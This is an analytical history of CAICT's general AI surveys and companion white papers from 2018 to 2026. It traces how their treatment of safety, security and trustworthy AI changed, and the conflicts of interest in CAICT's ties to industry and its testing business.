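# CAICT's artificial intelligence white papers and their treatment of trust and safety, 2018 to 2026

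## CAICT and what counts as its annual AI white paper

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Since 2018 CAICT has published general surveys of artificial intelligence that cover the technology, its uses in industry, and the policies of China and other countries. It called the early surveys white papers and the later ones reports. It also publishes companion papers on single subjects, such as AI security, trustworthy AI or the governance of large models (the systems behind chatbots).

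The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated several of these texts into English. CSET (2023) introduced a selection as a source on how Chinese experts see their AI industry's competitiveness and prospects. That description treats the papers as evidence of expert opinion and does not settle how far the ministry shares that opinion.

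### An institute inside the ministry

CAICT's *新基建产品手册* (2020), a "product manual" for local governments and companies that were building 5G networks, data centres and AI systems, describes CAICT as a research institution directly under MIIT that supports work on strategy, planning, policy, standards, testing and certification. The rest of the manual is a catalogue of research results and services. The same institute therefore helps the ministry prepare policy, works on the standards that firms follow, tests the firms' products and offers them services.

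The Washington think tank CSIS, in its *Original Source* entry on CAICT, similarly describes a ministry research institution that often publishes white papers and has an important role in China's digital industries. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 study, looked for Chinese bodies with government links that do work similar to the AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain. It named CAICT as a promising counterpart for evaluations, meaning tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave. CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI since 2018 and manages an AI evaluation laboratory with MIIT "key laboratory" status.

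CAICT's main channel to companies is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟), which it manages. AIIA brings together private companies, universities and other organisations that work on AI, and CAICT uses it for joint papers, tests and pledges. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, leading the alliance probably gives CAICT strong influence over the industry.

Companies can also influence CAICT. It wrote its 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI with JD Explore Academy, the e-commerce company JD's think tank. Companies also have a commercial reason to submit their models to CAICT's tests, since a good score helps them sell. An institute that wants firms to join its alliance, take its tests and co-write its papers has some reason not to alarm them. This is a reason to ask who gains from a recommendation, though it doesn't prove that any particular sentence in a survey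 serves a company.

### What such a paper can do

CAICT's white papers are surveys, not formal statements of government policy, which is what "white paper" means in many countries. The front matter includes a copyright notice and a request that anyone who uses the text credit CAICT, but it imposes no duty on AI developers. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* (2022) invites criticism and correction in its preface. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026), the "AI Industry Development Research Report", does the same and apologizes for the writing team's limited time and knowledge. Regulators also ask for comments on draft rules, but no binding version follows a CAICT survey.

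The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and main online censor, has binding power over AI products. Companies need its review before they may offer generative AI to the public. CAICT's surveys are not binding.

The surveys collect market figures, technical developments, company cases and foreign laws in one place. In the preface to *人工智能发展报告 (2024 年)* (2024), the "AI Development Report", CAICT says the report's purpose is to share its findings with industry and help the AI industry flourish. The surveys also serve as a signal to companies, because CAICT helps prepare policy and standards. When it starts to write about a new risk, companies may reasonably guess that tests or standards on that risk could follow.

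It is hard to tell where a theme in a survey originated, though, because it can come from the ministry, the companies or CAICT's own testing work. Timing helps a little. CAICT opens the 2024 survey by citing remarks by Xi Jinping and a January 2024 State Council meeting on AI in manufacturing, so that passage plainly follows existing policy. A theme that appeared in a survey before any official document mentioned it would be better evidence of what CAICT or the companies themselves thought.

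### Which editions exist

Scope is a better guide than title to which CAICT papers belong together. Nine of the 22 entries in *Collection of 2023 white papers*, a list on CAICT's English-language site, have "report" in the title instead of "white paper". A general survey covers AI as a whole, and four editions meet that test.

| Edition | General survey | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI Development White Paper, in parts | 2018 |
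| 2019–2021 | None confirmed | |
| 2022 | AI White Paper | April 2022 |
| 2023 | None found | |
| 2024 | AI Development Report (No. 202409) | December 2024 |
| 2025 | AI Industry Development Research Report (No. 202516) | January 2026 |
| 2026 | None confirmed | |

The prefaces suggest that the newest paper continues the series, despite the word "industry" in its title. In both the 2024 and 2025 editions, CAICT promises to cover the same four subjects in the same order: directions of technical innovation, priorities for industrial upgrading, trends in adoption and progress in safety governance. Both prefaces also close with the hope of sharing the results with industry, in nearly identical words.

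The evidence that no paper was published is stronger for some gaps in the table than for others. For 2023 it is decent, because none of the 22 papers on CAICT's own list is a general survey of AI. But the list is incomplete. It omits a November 2023 paper on the governance of large models, so it could in principle also omit a survey.

It is unclear whether CAICT published a general survey of AI between 2019 and 2021. CSET's selection of seven noteworthy translations includes the 2021 paper on trustworthy AI but no general survey from those years, though one could exist outside the selection. No 2026 edition had been confirmed by early December, but the last two editions came out in December and January, so this is only weak evidence that there won't be one.

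The series as a whole is therefore not annual. The term fits the 2024 and 2025 editions, although even these appeared thirteen months apart.

CAICT's papers can be confused with those of another MIIT think tank, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which published a similarly titled "Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper" in 2018 and again in 2021. Those papers concern technical standards. CAICT's serial numbers can also mislead, because they follow the edition year rather than the publication date. The AI survey numbered 202516 came out in January 2026, while CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026), a report on the digital economy numbered 202512, came out two months later.

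### From white paper to blue book

In a short notice at the front of the 2024 survey, CAICT announces that its "Jizhi" (集智, "gathering intelligence") white papers are now "Jizhi" blue books, and that the editorial approach and quality standards will stay the same. CAICT gives no reason for the change.

The new name applied to the whole series, not only to the AI papers. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书 (2024 年)* (2025), a survey of computing power from January 2025, carries the same notice. CAICT's *云计算白皮书 (2024 年)* (2024), its paper on cloud computing, still used the old name in July 2024, so the change came between July and December of that year. It may have come after September, the date of the last update to CAICT's *Collection of 2024 white papers* (2024), which still used the old name. But the collection is an English web page with four entries, and its heading could have been out of date.

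The 2025 edition of the AI survey drops both the words "blue book" and the notice, and calls itself a research report. CAICT had already used "blue paper report" for the November 2023 paper on large models. By CAICT's own account, the renaming does not indicate a change of content. However, someone who searches only for an "AI white paper" will find the 2022 edition and miss the two that followed.

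### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose one each time. CSET used "security" for AI anquan in the title of a 2019 paper by the standardization institute, but "safety" for anquan in its translation of the 2022 CAICT survey, in the phrase "trustworthiness and safety". Both choices are defensible, but they mean that the number of times "safety" occurs in an English version depends partly on the translators' decisions.

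The context often shows whether anquan means safety or security. In the preface to the 2024 cloud computing paper, CAICT mentions cloud anquan next to "cloud sovereignty" and American efforts to keep technology from leaking abroad, so the word clearly means security there. When CAICT writes about AI, it uses the word for both. Its 2024 survey lists denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it fails, among the anquan problems of AI systems, along with made-up facts in model output. Such an attack could hit any website, while the made-up facts result from how the model itself works. An English reader who sees such a passage under the heading "AI safety" may expect a discussion of systems that escape human control but find several sentences about ordinary cybersecurity.

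The word also has political senses. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, on the Communist Party's stock phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". In Sheehan's reading, the phrase historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology, and much less to the technical safety of the systems. The word also covers control of content, as in CAICT's tests of model safety, which include "public order and morality" alongside gender bias and violent material.

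The heading over a passage is therefore a poor guide to whether it concerns safety or security. The harm CAICT describes, its cause and its victim are more useful guides. An intruder stealing a model's data is a security problem, while a model giving dangerous advice to an ordinary user is a safety problem. If an attacker tricks a model into giving that advice, the problem is both, and "anquan" is arguably a better word for it than either.

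### How to compare the editions

The surveys can be compared on four features: whether safety has its own chapter, how many pages it gets, which risks CAICT names, and whom CAICT asks to act. The first two show how much space CAICT gave safety. The named risks show what CAICT meant by anquan in a given year, which is unclear from the word alone. Whom CAICT asks to act matters because asking companies to regulate themselves is a different policy from calling for a new law, even when the risk is the same.

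Page counts need the most care of the four, although they look the most objective. The 2018 edition came out in parts, so it is unclear which total to divide by. In the later editions, some of the relevant material lies outside the safety chapter. The 2024 survey's chapter on applications includes advice to companies on managing AI risk, and the 2025 survey introduces CAICT's own safety benchmark in a chapter on the industry's "ecosystem". The total length also changes, from 57 pages in 2024 to 67 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition adds a chapter on international cooperation, some of which deals with global governance. A safety chapter of unchanged length would therefore take up a smaller share of the 2025 edition.

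The number of pages is also a crude measure, because a page that summarises European law counts as much as a page on what Chinese developers should do, though only the second contains a recommendation from CAICT. The risks a paper covers and the groups it addresses therefore deserve more weight than its length.

The most serious weakness of counting pages only in the general surveys is that CAICT can cover safety in a separate paper. A small share in a general survey may mean that the institute cared little about safety, or that it had just written about it at length elsewhere. The 2022 survey, for instance, came nine months after the white paper on trustworthy AI. A count from the general surveys alone would yield no pages for 2023, although in November of that year CAICT published a whole paper on governing large models, which discussed sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and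 the loss of human control over AI systems.

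## 2018 to 2020: safety as a recommendation to industry

CAICT's first general survey, the 2018 AI Development White Paper, came out in parts. CAICT published the part on industry applications in December 2018, jointly with its industry alliance, AIIA. This volume has 47 pages and four chapters: a short history of AI, a map of the industry, a long account of products and their uses, and forecasts and advice. No chapter is about safety, and CAICT discusses the risks of AI mainly on pages 45 and 46, in less than a page of text. The share may be different for the 2018 edition as a whole, which also includes a volume on technical architecture.

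Safety was also missing from the outline of CAICT's *2018 世界人工智能产业发展蓝皮书* ("World AI Industry Development Blue Book"), which accompanied a September conference in Shanghai and included material from the research firm Gartner. Its five parts cover the business environment, technology, companies, investment and industrial development.

### Advice to the makers of AI products

The white paper's closing chapter gives five pieces of advice, and the second is to take AI's safety risks seriously. Makers of ordinary industrial products specify every function in advance, but CAICT says AI products learn, adapt and act on their own, which makes their risks harder to foresee. CAICT's examples are all physical accidents. Driverless cars are prone to crash in unusual weather or on difficult roads. A robot caused casualties at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015, and in 2016 a Chinese service robot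 called Xiaopang ("Little Fatty") went out of control and hurt someone. CAICT expects the same danger from future household and care robots.

The passage recommends that companies supplying AI products respond with better technology, more training on data, and safety evaluations. It proposes no legal duty, penalty or regulator.

The most concrete safety proposal comes in the next recommendation, on building "innovation platforms" to promote the industry. CAICT calls for a system to assess the safety of robots, connected vehicles, smart devices and similar products, from design through deployment and upgrades to disposal. Assessors would look for risks in the data, the algorithms and the platform. CAICT presents the system as a way to raise the quality of AI products as well as their safety. CAICT also had a stake in the proposal, since it began evaluating other organisations' AI that same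 year.

### Too weak, not too strong

CAICT's central claim about risk, made in the same short passage, is that the real danger comes from AI too weak to cope with complex settings, rather than from AI so strong that it threatens human survival, as some people fear. This claim reflects CAICT's low opinion of deep learning, the main AI technique of the time, which it compares to a conditioned reflex, without the flexibility or logic of human thought. CAICT sees no sign yet of "strong AI", meaning machines with human-like general intelligence.

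This was a reasonable description of the products on sale in 2018. A car that misreads the road in bad weather is dangerous because it isn't good enough at driving. The two robot accidents are weaker evidence because CAICT gives no cause for either. An operator's mistake or a missing safety barrier could explain them just as well.

The claim is also convenient for companies. If AI is dangerous because it is weak, making it more capable also makes it safer, and nobody has to choose between safety and progress. Two of the three remedies CAICT suggests, better technology and more training, are things companies would pursue anyway.

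Other advice in the same chapter doesn't fit well with the "too weak, not too strong" claim. On employment, CAICT warns of harm from AI that does its job well. It says AI already reads medical images about as well as experienced doctors, or better, and that surgeons may face the same challenge. CAICT also advises the industry to look for routes to strong AI, including brain-inspired computing and links between brains and computers. It says that theory can neither prove nor disprove that strong AI is possible, but it attaches no safety condition to the search and doesn't discuss what would happen if it succeeded. The claim is therefore best read as a judgement about the technology of 2018.

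### Facial recognition as a success story

CAICT gives more space to the safety AI can provide than to the risks it creates. A section on public safety (pages 36 to 39) covers policing, counter-terrorism and disaster relief. CAICT reports that police used live facial recognition in Tiananmen Square during the 2017 National Day holiday. The system raised more than 90 alarms, which led to more than 60 useful checks and more than 50 correct identifications. At a summit in Xiamen the same year, a similar system helped police catch more than 20 fugitives.

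In this section, CAICT criticises facial recognition only for inaccuracy, citing software used by London's Metropolitan Police, which produced 104 alerts, only two of them correct matches. By CAICT's own figures, roughly a third to a half of the Tiananmen alarms also led to no correct identification, though this estimate is imprecise because CAICT counts alarms in one case and people in the other. It doesn't comment on these errors, or discuss who was on the watch list or whether the police should scan a holiday crowd at all. It also lists an armed robot among China's counter-terrorism equipment without discussing who controls the weapon.

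Privacy was already a public issue in China. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a June 2021 study by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, reports that the head of the internet company Baidu met intense opposition online in 2018 when he said that Chinese people would readily trade privacy for convenience. It also cites a 2019 survey in which more than 70 percent of respondents were worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. CAICT's white paper recommends research on privacy legislation, but as part of its advice on getting more data to AI developers.

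The commercial setting may explain some of this. MERICS points out that the Chinese government is often a major customer of AI companies. In an admiring passage on start-ups, CAICT mentions that the facial-recognition company CloudWalk had set up a joint laboratory with the Ministry of Public Security. Because CAICT wrote the survey with an industry alliance, it was unlikely to question such business.

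### The AI Security White Paper

Three months earlier, on 18 September 2018, CAICT's security research institute had published a separate AI Security White Paper, which covered risk at much greater length. "Security" in the title is again *anquan*. *Translation* (2019), a set of English excerpts from DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy, includes the paper's division of the risks into six classes.

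| Class of risk | What CAICT puts in it |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses and backdoors in networks and machine-learning software; malicious uses of AI |
| Data security | Biased or altered training data; leaks of private data |
| Algorithmic security | Faulty models; decisions that people cannot explain |
| Information security | AI used to spread information; harmful content in smart products |
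| Societal security | Unemployment, ethical harm, physical injury |
| National security | Military uses; threats to the political system, including through public opinion |

The first four classes mostly concern where a problem starts, and the last two concern who suffers from it. One event can belong to several classes, as it would if biased training data caused a faulty decision that could injure someone. CAICT allows for this, saying that risks in cyberspace will pass more directly to society, the economy and politics as AI spreads through them.

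The December survey differs partly in emphasis. All the examples in its safety passage are of physical injury, which is a minor item in the September paper. CAICT also counts unemployment as a security risk in September but treats it under a separate heading in December.

The two papers also differ on what makes AI dangerous. The September paper, by CAICT's security specialists, names two sources of risk, immature technology and malicious use. The safety passage in the December industry survey mentions only immaturity. Malicious use is the harder case for the "too weak" claim, because an attacker wants AI that works well. The simplest explanation is that different teams wrote for different readers, but the survey's readers got a more reassuring account of the risks.

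The two papers agree on surveillance. CAICT's definition of AI security includes wider use of AI in cybersecurity and public safety. CAICT lists censorship of online content and monitoring of public opinion as useful applications, and it wants AI companies to work more closely with companies that supply public security. In these excerpts, the paper on AI security is no more critical of state surveillance than the other paper.

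In the security paper, CAICT makes seven groups of recommendations and asks much more of the government. The first group is about technological independence. CAICT argues that China's AI industry is strong in applications but weak in foundations such as chips and basic algorithms, and treats the resulting dependence as a security problem. It also calls for a single law on personal information that draws on the European Union's data protection rules, and for clear legal liability when AI products cause harm. It recommends that regulators run trial supervision schemes for recommendation systems, automated driving, service robots and smart homes.

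Some of the ethics advice sounds closer to later debates about advanced AI. CAICT wants AI to be more consistent with human values and countries to avoid an AI arms race. It opens its discussion of AI security with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk supported. But none of the six classes of risk covers humans losing control of a powerful system. In its advice on international cooperation, CAICT even recommends research to move AI from specialised towards general intelligence, much as it does in the December survey.

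### What came from the ministry's plan

MIIT had set out its own priorities in a Three-Year Action Plan for 2018 to 2020, dated 12 December 2017, nine months before the AI Security White Paper and a year before the general survey. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the full text. In the survey's preface, CAICT names the plan among the national policies that it credits with good results.

One passage in the survey follows the plan almost phrase by phrase, too closely to be a coincidence. MIIT and CAICT both list speech recognition, visual recognition and natural language processing as basic fields, followed by industry, medicine, finance and transport, in the same order. Both call for high-quality training resources, standard test data and more sharing in these fields, and then for open cloud platforms that offer knowledge graphs, algorithm training and product optimisation.

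CAICT's proposal for safety assessment, which directly follows this passage, also has a basis in the plan. MIIT wanted an evaluation system for the reliability and safety of important AI products, and a third-party testing platform by 2020. CAICT added that assessment should cover a product's whole life and the risks in data, algorithms and platforms. These additions are some evidence of its own thinking, or at least of its experience with testing, within a framework the ministry had already set.

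The plan also helps explain why CAICT treats safety so much as a matter of performance. MIIT set numerical targets for many products. By 2020, facial recognition in complex, moving scenes was to detect more than 97 percent of faces and identify more than 90 percent correctly. Systems for medical images were to miss fewer than 1 percent of common diseases and raise false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Such targets make a product safer when its main danger is error, but they do not protect against someone using an accurate system to do harm.

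The AI Security White Paper also shows MIIT's influence. It recommends using AI to find software vulnerabilities, warn of threats and detect attacks, the same three uses the ministry wanted companies to pursue. But CAICT goes well beyond the ministry on law and ethics, where MIIT promised little more than research on relevant policies and laws. The State Council, which ranks above MIIT, had already raised those subjects in its AI development plan of July 2017. According to MERICS, the plan called for laws, ethical norms and a security assessment framework by 2025.

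The main safety proposals in both CAICT papers had precedents in government policy. But the dates don't show who had each idea first, because CAICT may have contributed to the plan it later followed.

### Companion papers and the role of companies

After 2018 CAICT developed the subject in companion papers. *人工智能数据安全白皮书（2019 年）* ("AI Data Security White Paper") refers back to CAICT's 2018 security paper and calls technical progress a double-edged sword. It covers strategies, ethical norms, laws, technology and standards in China and abroad in about 13 pages, then makes seven recommendations. The first is to give equal weight to development and security; ethics and legislation come next. Technological independence, which came first in the 2018 list, no longer has its own heading, perhaps only because the 2019 paper has a narrower subject. CAICT's security institute published an AI Security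 Framework in December 2020.

CAICT and AIIA also wrote a White Paper on AI Governance, which MERICS (2021) lists in a timeline, apparently under September 2020. It is probably the "recent white paper" in which MERICS says CAICT named companies as the main bodies responsible for governing AI in the near term. If so, it stated directly what the 2018 survey had only implied by addressing its safety advice to suppliers. It would also be a shift in emphasis from the AI Security White Paper, in which CAICT wanted companies to discipline themselves but also asked for closer government supervision.

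This view suited the companies in the alliance that co-wrote the paper. MERICS found that China's leadership also wanted companies to regulate themselves, while regulators kept the final say over the rules. AIIA had started a Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline, which MERICS counts among the three most important Chinese documents on AI ethics of the period.

MERICS found little evidence that such commitments changed what companies did. Few companies had turned their principles into concrete procedures, and many were reluctant to pay for slow and costly safeguards. The facial-recognition company Megvii was one of the few with an ethics committee, but one of its listed foreign members said he had never joined.

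## 2021 and 2022: trustworthiness becomes a main theme

In July 2021 CAICT published a white paper on "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能), and in April 2022 its general survey named trust as one of three directions for AI's development. Trust and governance fill about half of that survey, whereas safety got less than a page in the 2018 industry volume. CSET translated the trustworthy AI paper into English in August 2021 and the survey in June 2022, and included both in its *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers* (2023).

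### From principles to company practice

CAICT wrote the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with JD Explore Academy, part of the online retailer JD. CAICT released it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to the journalist He Wei in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021). The paper's preface treats the argument over principles as largely settled. The G20 had proposed a set of AI principles in 2019, and the European Union and the United States had put user trust at the centre of theirs. CAICT and JD Explore Academy thought industry's urgent task was to build such principles into technologies and products.

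There is no agreed definition of trustworthy AI. Most versions aim to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, according to Matt Sheehan's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), written for MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy. In the 2022 survey, CAICT cites its own 2021 paper and instead defines trustworthy AI as a methodology with which industry puts the requirements of AI governance into practice. This definition covers how a company works as well as what its product is like. One advantage is that an outsider can check whether a company keeps records or tests for bias, but a company could complete every step and still sell an unreliable system.

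The framework centres on five qualities. In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (2023), a set of slides for a foreign audience, Wang Yuntao of CAICT matched these qualities with measures for the design, testing and operation of a product. The table lists some of these measures.

| Quality | Examples of what a company does |
|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Lets a human take over; tests resistance to attack |
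| Transparent and explainable | Labels the system as AI; assesses whether people can understand its decisions |
| Protective of data | Assesses data risks; applies differential privacy |
| Clear about responsibility | Keeps logs; sets up a way to compensate for harm |
| Diverse and inclusive | Uses varied data samples; tests for fairness |

Laws and ethical norms are above these qualities in the framework. The supporting technologies are below the qualities, followed by each company's culture and management, and then by standards and assessments for the whole industry.

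To explain why principles need these mechanisms, Wang's slides criticize "empty talk" of trustworthy AI, point out how hard it is to get programmers to solve ethical problems, and cite scholars who see corporate ethics codes as "moral whitewashing". MERICS had made much the same complaint about Chinese companies in 2021. In Wang's examples, a video platform can use complaints to recommend less of what a user dislikes, and the maker of a deepfake tool can add a visible label for viewers and a hidden watermark for regulators. Wang gave no figures on how well either measure works.

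The framework also shows a company's influence. Wang credited four "rulers" for judging trustworthiness (stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness) to Tao Dacheng, who led JD Explore Academy. CAICT used the same four headings for the research on trust in its 2022 survey. The overlap doesn't prove that JD chose them, since all four were established research fields, but they do suit a technology company. The quality missing from the four is clear responsibility, which depends less on research than on who is liable when something goes wrong.

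### Two ways to protect data

CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend wider use of federated learning and differential privacy, two methods that protect data in different ways.

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, which combines them and returns the updated model for another round. The method is meant for organisations such as hospitals that would benefit from a shared model but are not allowed to hand over their patients' files.

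Differential privacy addresses a different leak, in which someone who studies a finished model or a published statistic can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. To prevent this, the developer adds enough random noise to the calculation that including or removing that person's record never changes the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy but usually lower accuracy.

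CSET's summary of the recommendation as a way to make AI systems better at withstanding cyberattacks is only partly right. Both methods limit what an intruder can learn about individuals, but neither would stop someone from fooling a driverless car with an altered road sign. Federated learning can even make a model easier to corrupt, because the coordinator never sees the records that the participants train on.

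Companies also have a commercial reason to use these methods. In the 2022 survey, CAICT says privacy-preserving computation makes data "usable but not visible" and so gives AI models enough reliable data. As in 2018, CAICT valued privacy partly as a way to keep data flowing.

### Law, insurance and general intelligence

The 2021 paper also has recommendations beyond engineering. CAICT and JD Explore Academy call for commercial insurance for AI, more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), called "strong AI" in the 2018 survey.

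Insurance would partly fill the gap over responsibility. If an AI product injures someone, an insurer could pay the victim and recover the cost through premiums. To set those premiums, insurers would need evidence of how often different systems fail, so AI insurance would probably also create demand for independent testing.

The 2021 advice on AGI is clearly more cautious than in 2018, when CAICT encouraged such research. But CAICT's next general survey, in 2022, described models that handle text, images and speech together as a useful step towards more general AI, without any warning. The caution of 2021 therefore looks more specific to one paper than a settled position of the institute.

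### Trust as the third axis

In the general survey, published in April 2022, CAICT argues that three axes will define AI's next stage: technological innovation, engineering practice, and what CSET translates as "trustworthiness and safety" (可信安全). Innovation covers new algorithms, computing power and data. Engineering covers the tools and routines that turn a working model into a product a company can maintain. CAICT says that work on all three had been going on for years, but that engineering and trust now mattered more than before.

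The survey has 33 pages of text. Its technical chapter has about six pages on innovation and about two each on engineering and trust. Trust also takes up most of a separate governance chapter of about 14 pages, which brings its total to roughly 16. Around six of those pages summarise what international organisations and governments had done, from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to German rules for automated driving, and CAICT's own framework and proposals take up about as many.

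In the technical part, CAICT first describes how an attacker can poison training data, hide a backdoor in a model, or alter an input so that the model misreads it. Its examples are patterned glasses that confuse facial recognition and stickers that make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit. It considers methods for explaining AI decisions to be at an early stage. Researchers were trying to display a model's intermediate states, trace its behaviour to particular training examples, find which features of the input drove a prediction, or approximate part of a complex model with a simple one. To make decisions fairer, CAICT recommends balanced data, regular checks and algorithms that include a numerical measure of fairness.

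Its most interesting technical point is that these goals can conflict, so a developer who pursues one alone may damage another. CAICT wants research on how to balance them. It gives no example, but differential privacy is a good one. The noise that hides individuals can also blur the data on a small minority, which makes the model less accurate for that group. A company could then pass a privacy test partly by making its model less fair. CAICT also wants researchers to examine the whole system, including the operating system, outside software and hardware, because a robust model on an insecure server isn't safe.

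### A wider list of harms

In 2018 CAICT argued that AI was dangerous because it was too weak, and gave physical accidents as examples. By 2022 it listed a much wider range of risks. The list still included technical faults, which CAICT attributed to fragile models, opaque algorithms and biased training data, but CAICT said that risks also came from AI's effects on law, ethics and social order.

Several of its cases involve systems that did what their owners wanted. A programme on the state broadcaster CCTV exposed Chinese companies that had illegally collected customers' facial data for commercial use. The payments company Xsolla used an algorithm to identify "unengaged" staff and dismissed 147 people, which CAICT says was a third of its workforce. CAICT also cites media reports that an AI-controlled weapon killed an Iranian nuclear scientist. Better accuracy would not have prevented these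 harms, and might have made the first and third worse.

However, CAICT's list, published seven months before ChatGPT was released, doesn't cover the risks of large pre-trained models or generative AI. This is a large gap, since large pre-trained models were already a leading topic of the survey, and CAICT reports that their size and training data were growing about 300-fold a year. CAICT writes about generative AI only as an opportunity, giving examples such as digital newsreaders at CCTV and the news agency Xinhua, and doesn't mention deepfakes. It cites an American paper on the limitations and social effects of large language models, but only to support a remark that such models kept breaking records.

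### Who should act

CAICT gives its clearest instructions to companies, saying that they must face the problem of trust directly, regulate themselves and use their own initiative to make products trustworthy. It holds up as examples companies such as Google, Microsoft, Megvii and Tencent, which had adopted governance principles, and IBM, Microsoft, Huawei and JD, which had released tools for building trustworthy AI. It counts the adoption of such principles as progress without examining whether they changed anything.

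CAICT says that companies cannot do this alone, but it is vague about what others should do. It reports that international and Chinese standards bodies had been working on trustworthy AI since 2017 and that a Chinese draft standard on face data was open for comment, but proposes no new work for them. It asks almost nothing specific of government. It notes that China had no general AI law but doesn't call for one, although it had recommended more legislation nine months earlier.

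Its main proposal is to classify AI systems by autonomy and risk. CAICT would first divide them into systems that assist people, systems in which people and machines work together, and fully autonomous systems. It would then grade the systems in each group as medium-to-low, high or ultra-high risk, based on their importance and potential harm, which gives nine categories.

CAICT argues that such a scheme is needed because existing laws and policies require risk grading without explaining how to do it. Its examples include the EU's draft AI Act and China's 2021 guidelines on internet algorithms. The inclusion of the Chinese guidelines is surprising because CAICT's own ministry co-signed them. The criticism is mild, but it shows that CAICT does more in these surveys than repeat what the ministry has approved.

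CAICT's proposal has the same weakness, though. It fills one short paragraph, sets no thresholds between the levels and attaches no duties to any of them. The EU's draft banned some uses of AI, while CAICT doesn't say whether anyone should refuse to build or sell an ultra-high-risk system.

### Trust and the Five-Year Plan

CAICT presents trust mainly as a condition for using AI more widely. In the survey, it calls trust an indispensable safeguard as AI spreads through industry. It says that demand for safe and trustworthy AI had reached an unprecedented level because people now used AI throughout daily life and work. CAICT also expects trust to become a business. Data protection had already produced many companies that sell privacy technology, and CAICT predicts that technologies for stability and fairness will become important too.

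This argument fits the economic aims of China's 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, which CAICT cites at the start. In CAICT's summary, the plan calls for major research projects in frontier fields such as AI, a larger AI industry organised in regional clusters, and more use of AI in traditional industries. The first axis, innovation, corresponds closely to the research projects, and the second, engineering, to the wider use of AI. The third has no close counterpart in the summary, only a reference to the "healthy" development of the digital economy.

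CAICT had other political support for the theme. The 2021 preface quotes Xi Jinping's demand at a 2018 Politburo study session that AI be secure, reliable and controllable. But the language of trustworthy AI came largely from abroad, and CAICT seems to have taken it up before its ministry did. In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Sheehan (2022) observed that the ministry's leaders had not yet issued their own policy document on it.

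CAICT's ideas may even have influenced policy higher up in government. The Cyberspace Administration led the 2021 guidelines on internet algorithms, which refer to trustworthy algorithms, and Sheehan thinks the industry ministry (MIIT) probably asked for this. The OECD's policy database has a 2025 entry for the 2021 *White Paper on Trustworthy AI*. The entry lists MIIT as the responsible organisation and classes the paper as non-binding, but it dates from four years after publication, so it is weak evidence of what the ministry thought in 2021.

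### The tests CAICT was selling

CAICT already had a business testing AI for trustworthiness when it wrote the survey. Its industry alliance, AIIA, had issued practical guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2020 and published its first assessments, covering 16 commercial systems from 11 companies. In April 2021, three months before the white paper, CAICT launched what MacroPolo calls its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme and invited companies to submit products.

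CAICT and the alliance next certified facial recognition systems, issuing the first certificates in November 2021, according to Sheehan. In March 2022 CAICT began to assess how mobile apps handle face data, as Trivium China reported in *Watching the face watchers* (2022). Developers apply for the assessment themselves. CAICT also had a wider plan for trustworthy facial recognition, with a claimed 100 members by January 2022. Biometric Update, in *Telpo joins Chinese facial recognition best practices group*, lists the plan's activities as including standards, self-regulation, events and tests to answer the public's questions. Because the plan had to reassure the public and also promote the industry, CAICT had a reason to prefer good results.

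CAICT therefore has a conflict of interest, because it recommends that companies demonstrate trustworthiness, helps to define it, and then offers to assess it. In the 2022 survey, CAICT calls the alliance's results an important reference for customers choosing a product, but doesn't say that it manages the alliance, how many products failed or what score counted as a pass. Sheehan thought certification could speed up progress in making algorithms understandable if it was rigorous, or could become "bureaucratic rent seeking", in which an agency collects fees or influence for a certificate of little value.

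There were still good reasons to recommend testing. The ministry had asked for a third-party testing platform in 2017, so CAICT did not invent the need in order to sell a service. MacroPolo points out that shared benchmarks helped researchers improve image recognition and language processing, and suggests that tests of robustness or explainability could do the same. Regulators also needed the expertise. The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules of August 2021 required companies to explain their recommendation algorithms, and Sheehan expected CAICT to supply the tools for judging those explanations. He still saw a similar role for it in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which describes how MIIT supports AI regulation through the standards and testing work of bodies like CAICT.

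The survey does little to promote the assessments, since CAICT gives them only one sentence. The weak point is the lack of information about failures and pass marks, so customers and regulators cannot tell whether a test is demanding or easy.

### How similar is China's approach?

MacroPolo argues that the Chinese definition of trustworthy AI largely matches definitions elsewhere. The five qualities are almost identical to those in a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte and close to the OECD's. MacroPolo also notes that much of the 2021 paper reviews foreign work, and concludes that debates abroad about privacy and safety can reach Chinese policymakers indirectly.

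CAICT's own texts support the claim about definitions. According to Wang's slides, which refer to a study of 84 ethics documents from around the world, CAICT arrived at its key elements by analysing such texts. A list compiled from international documents was bound to resemble them, so the match shows that CAICT read and accepted the common vocabulary. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese companies or agencies would apply the words in the same way.

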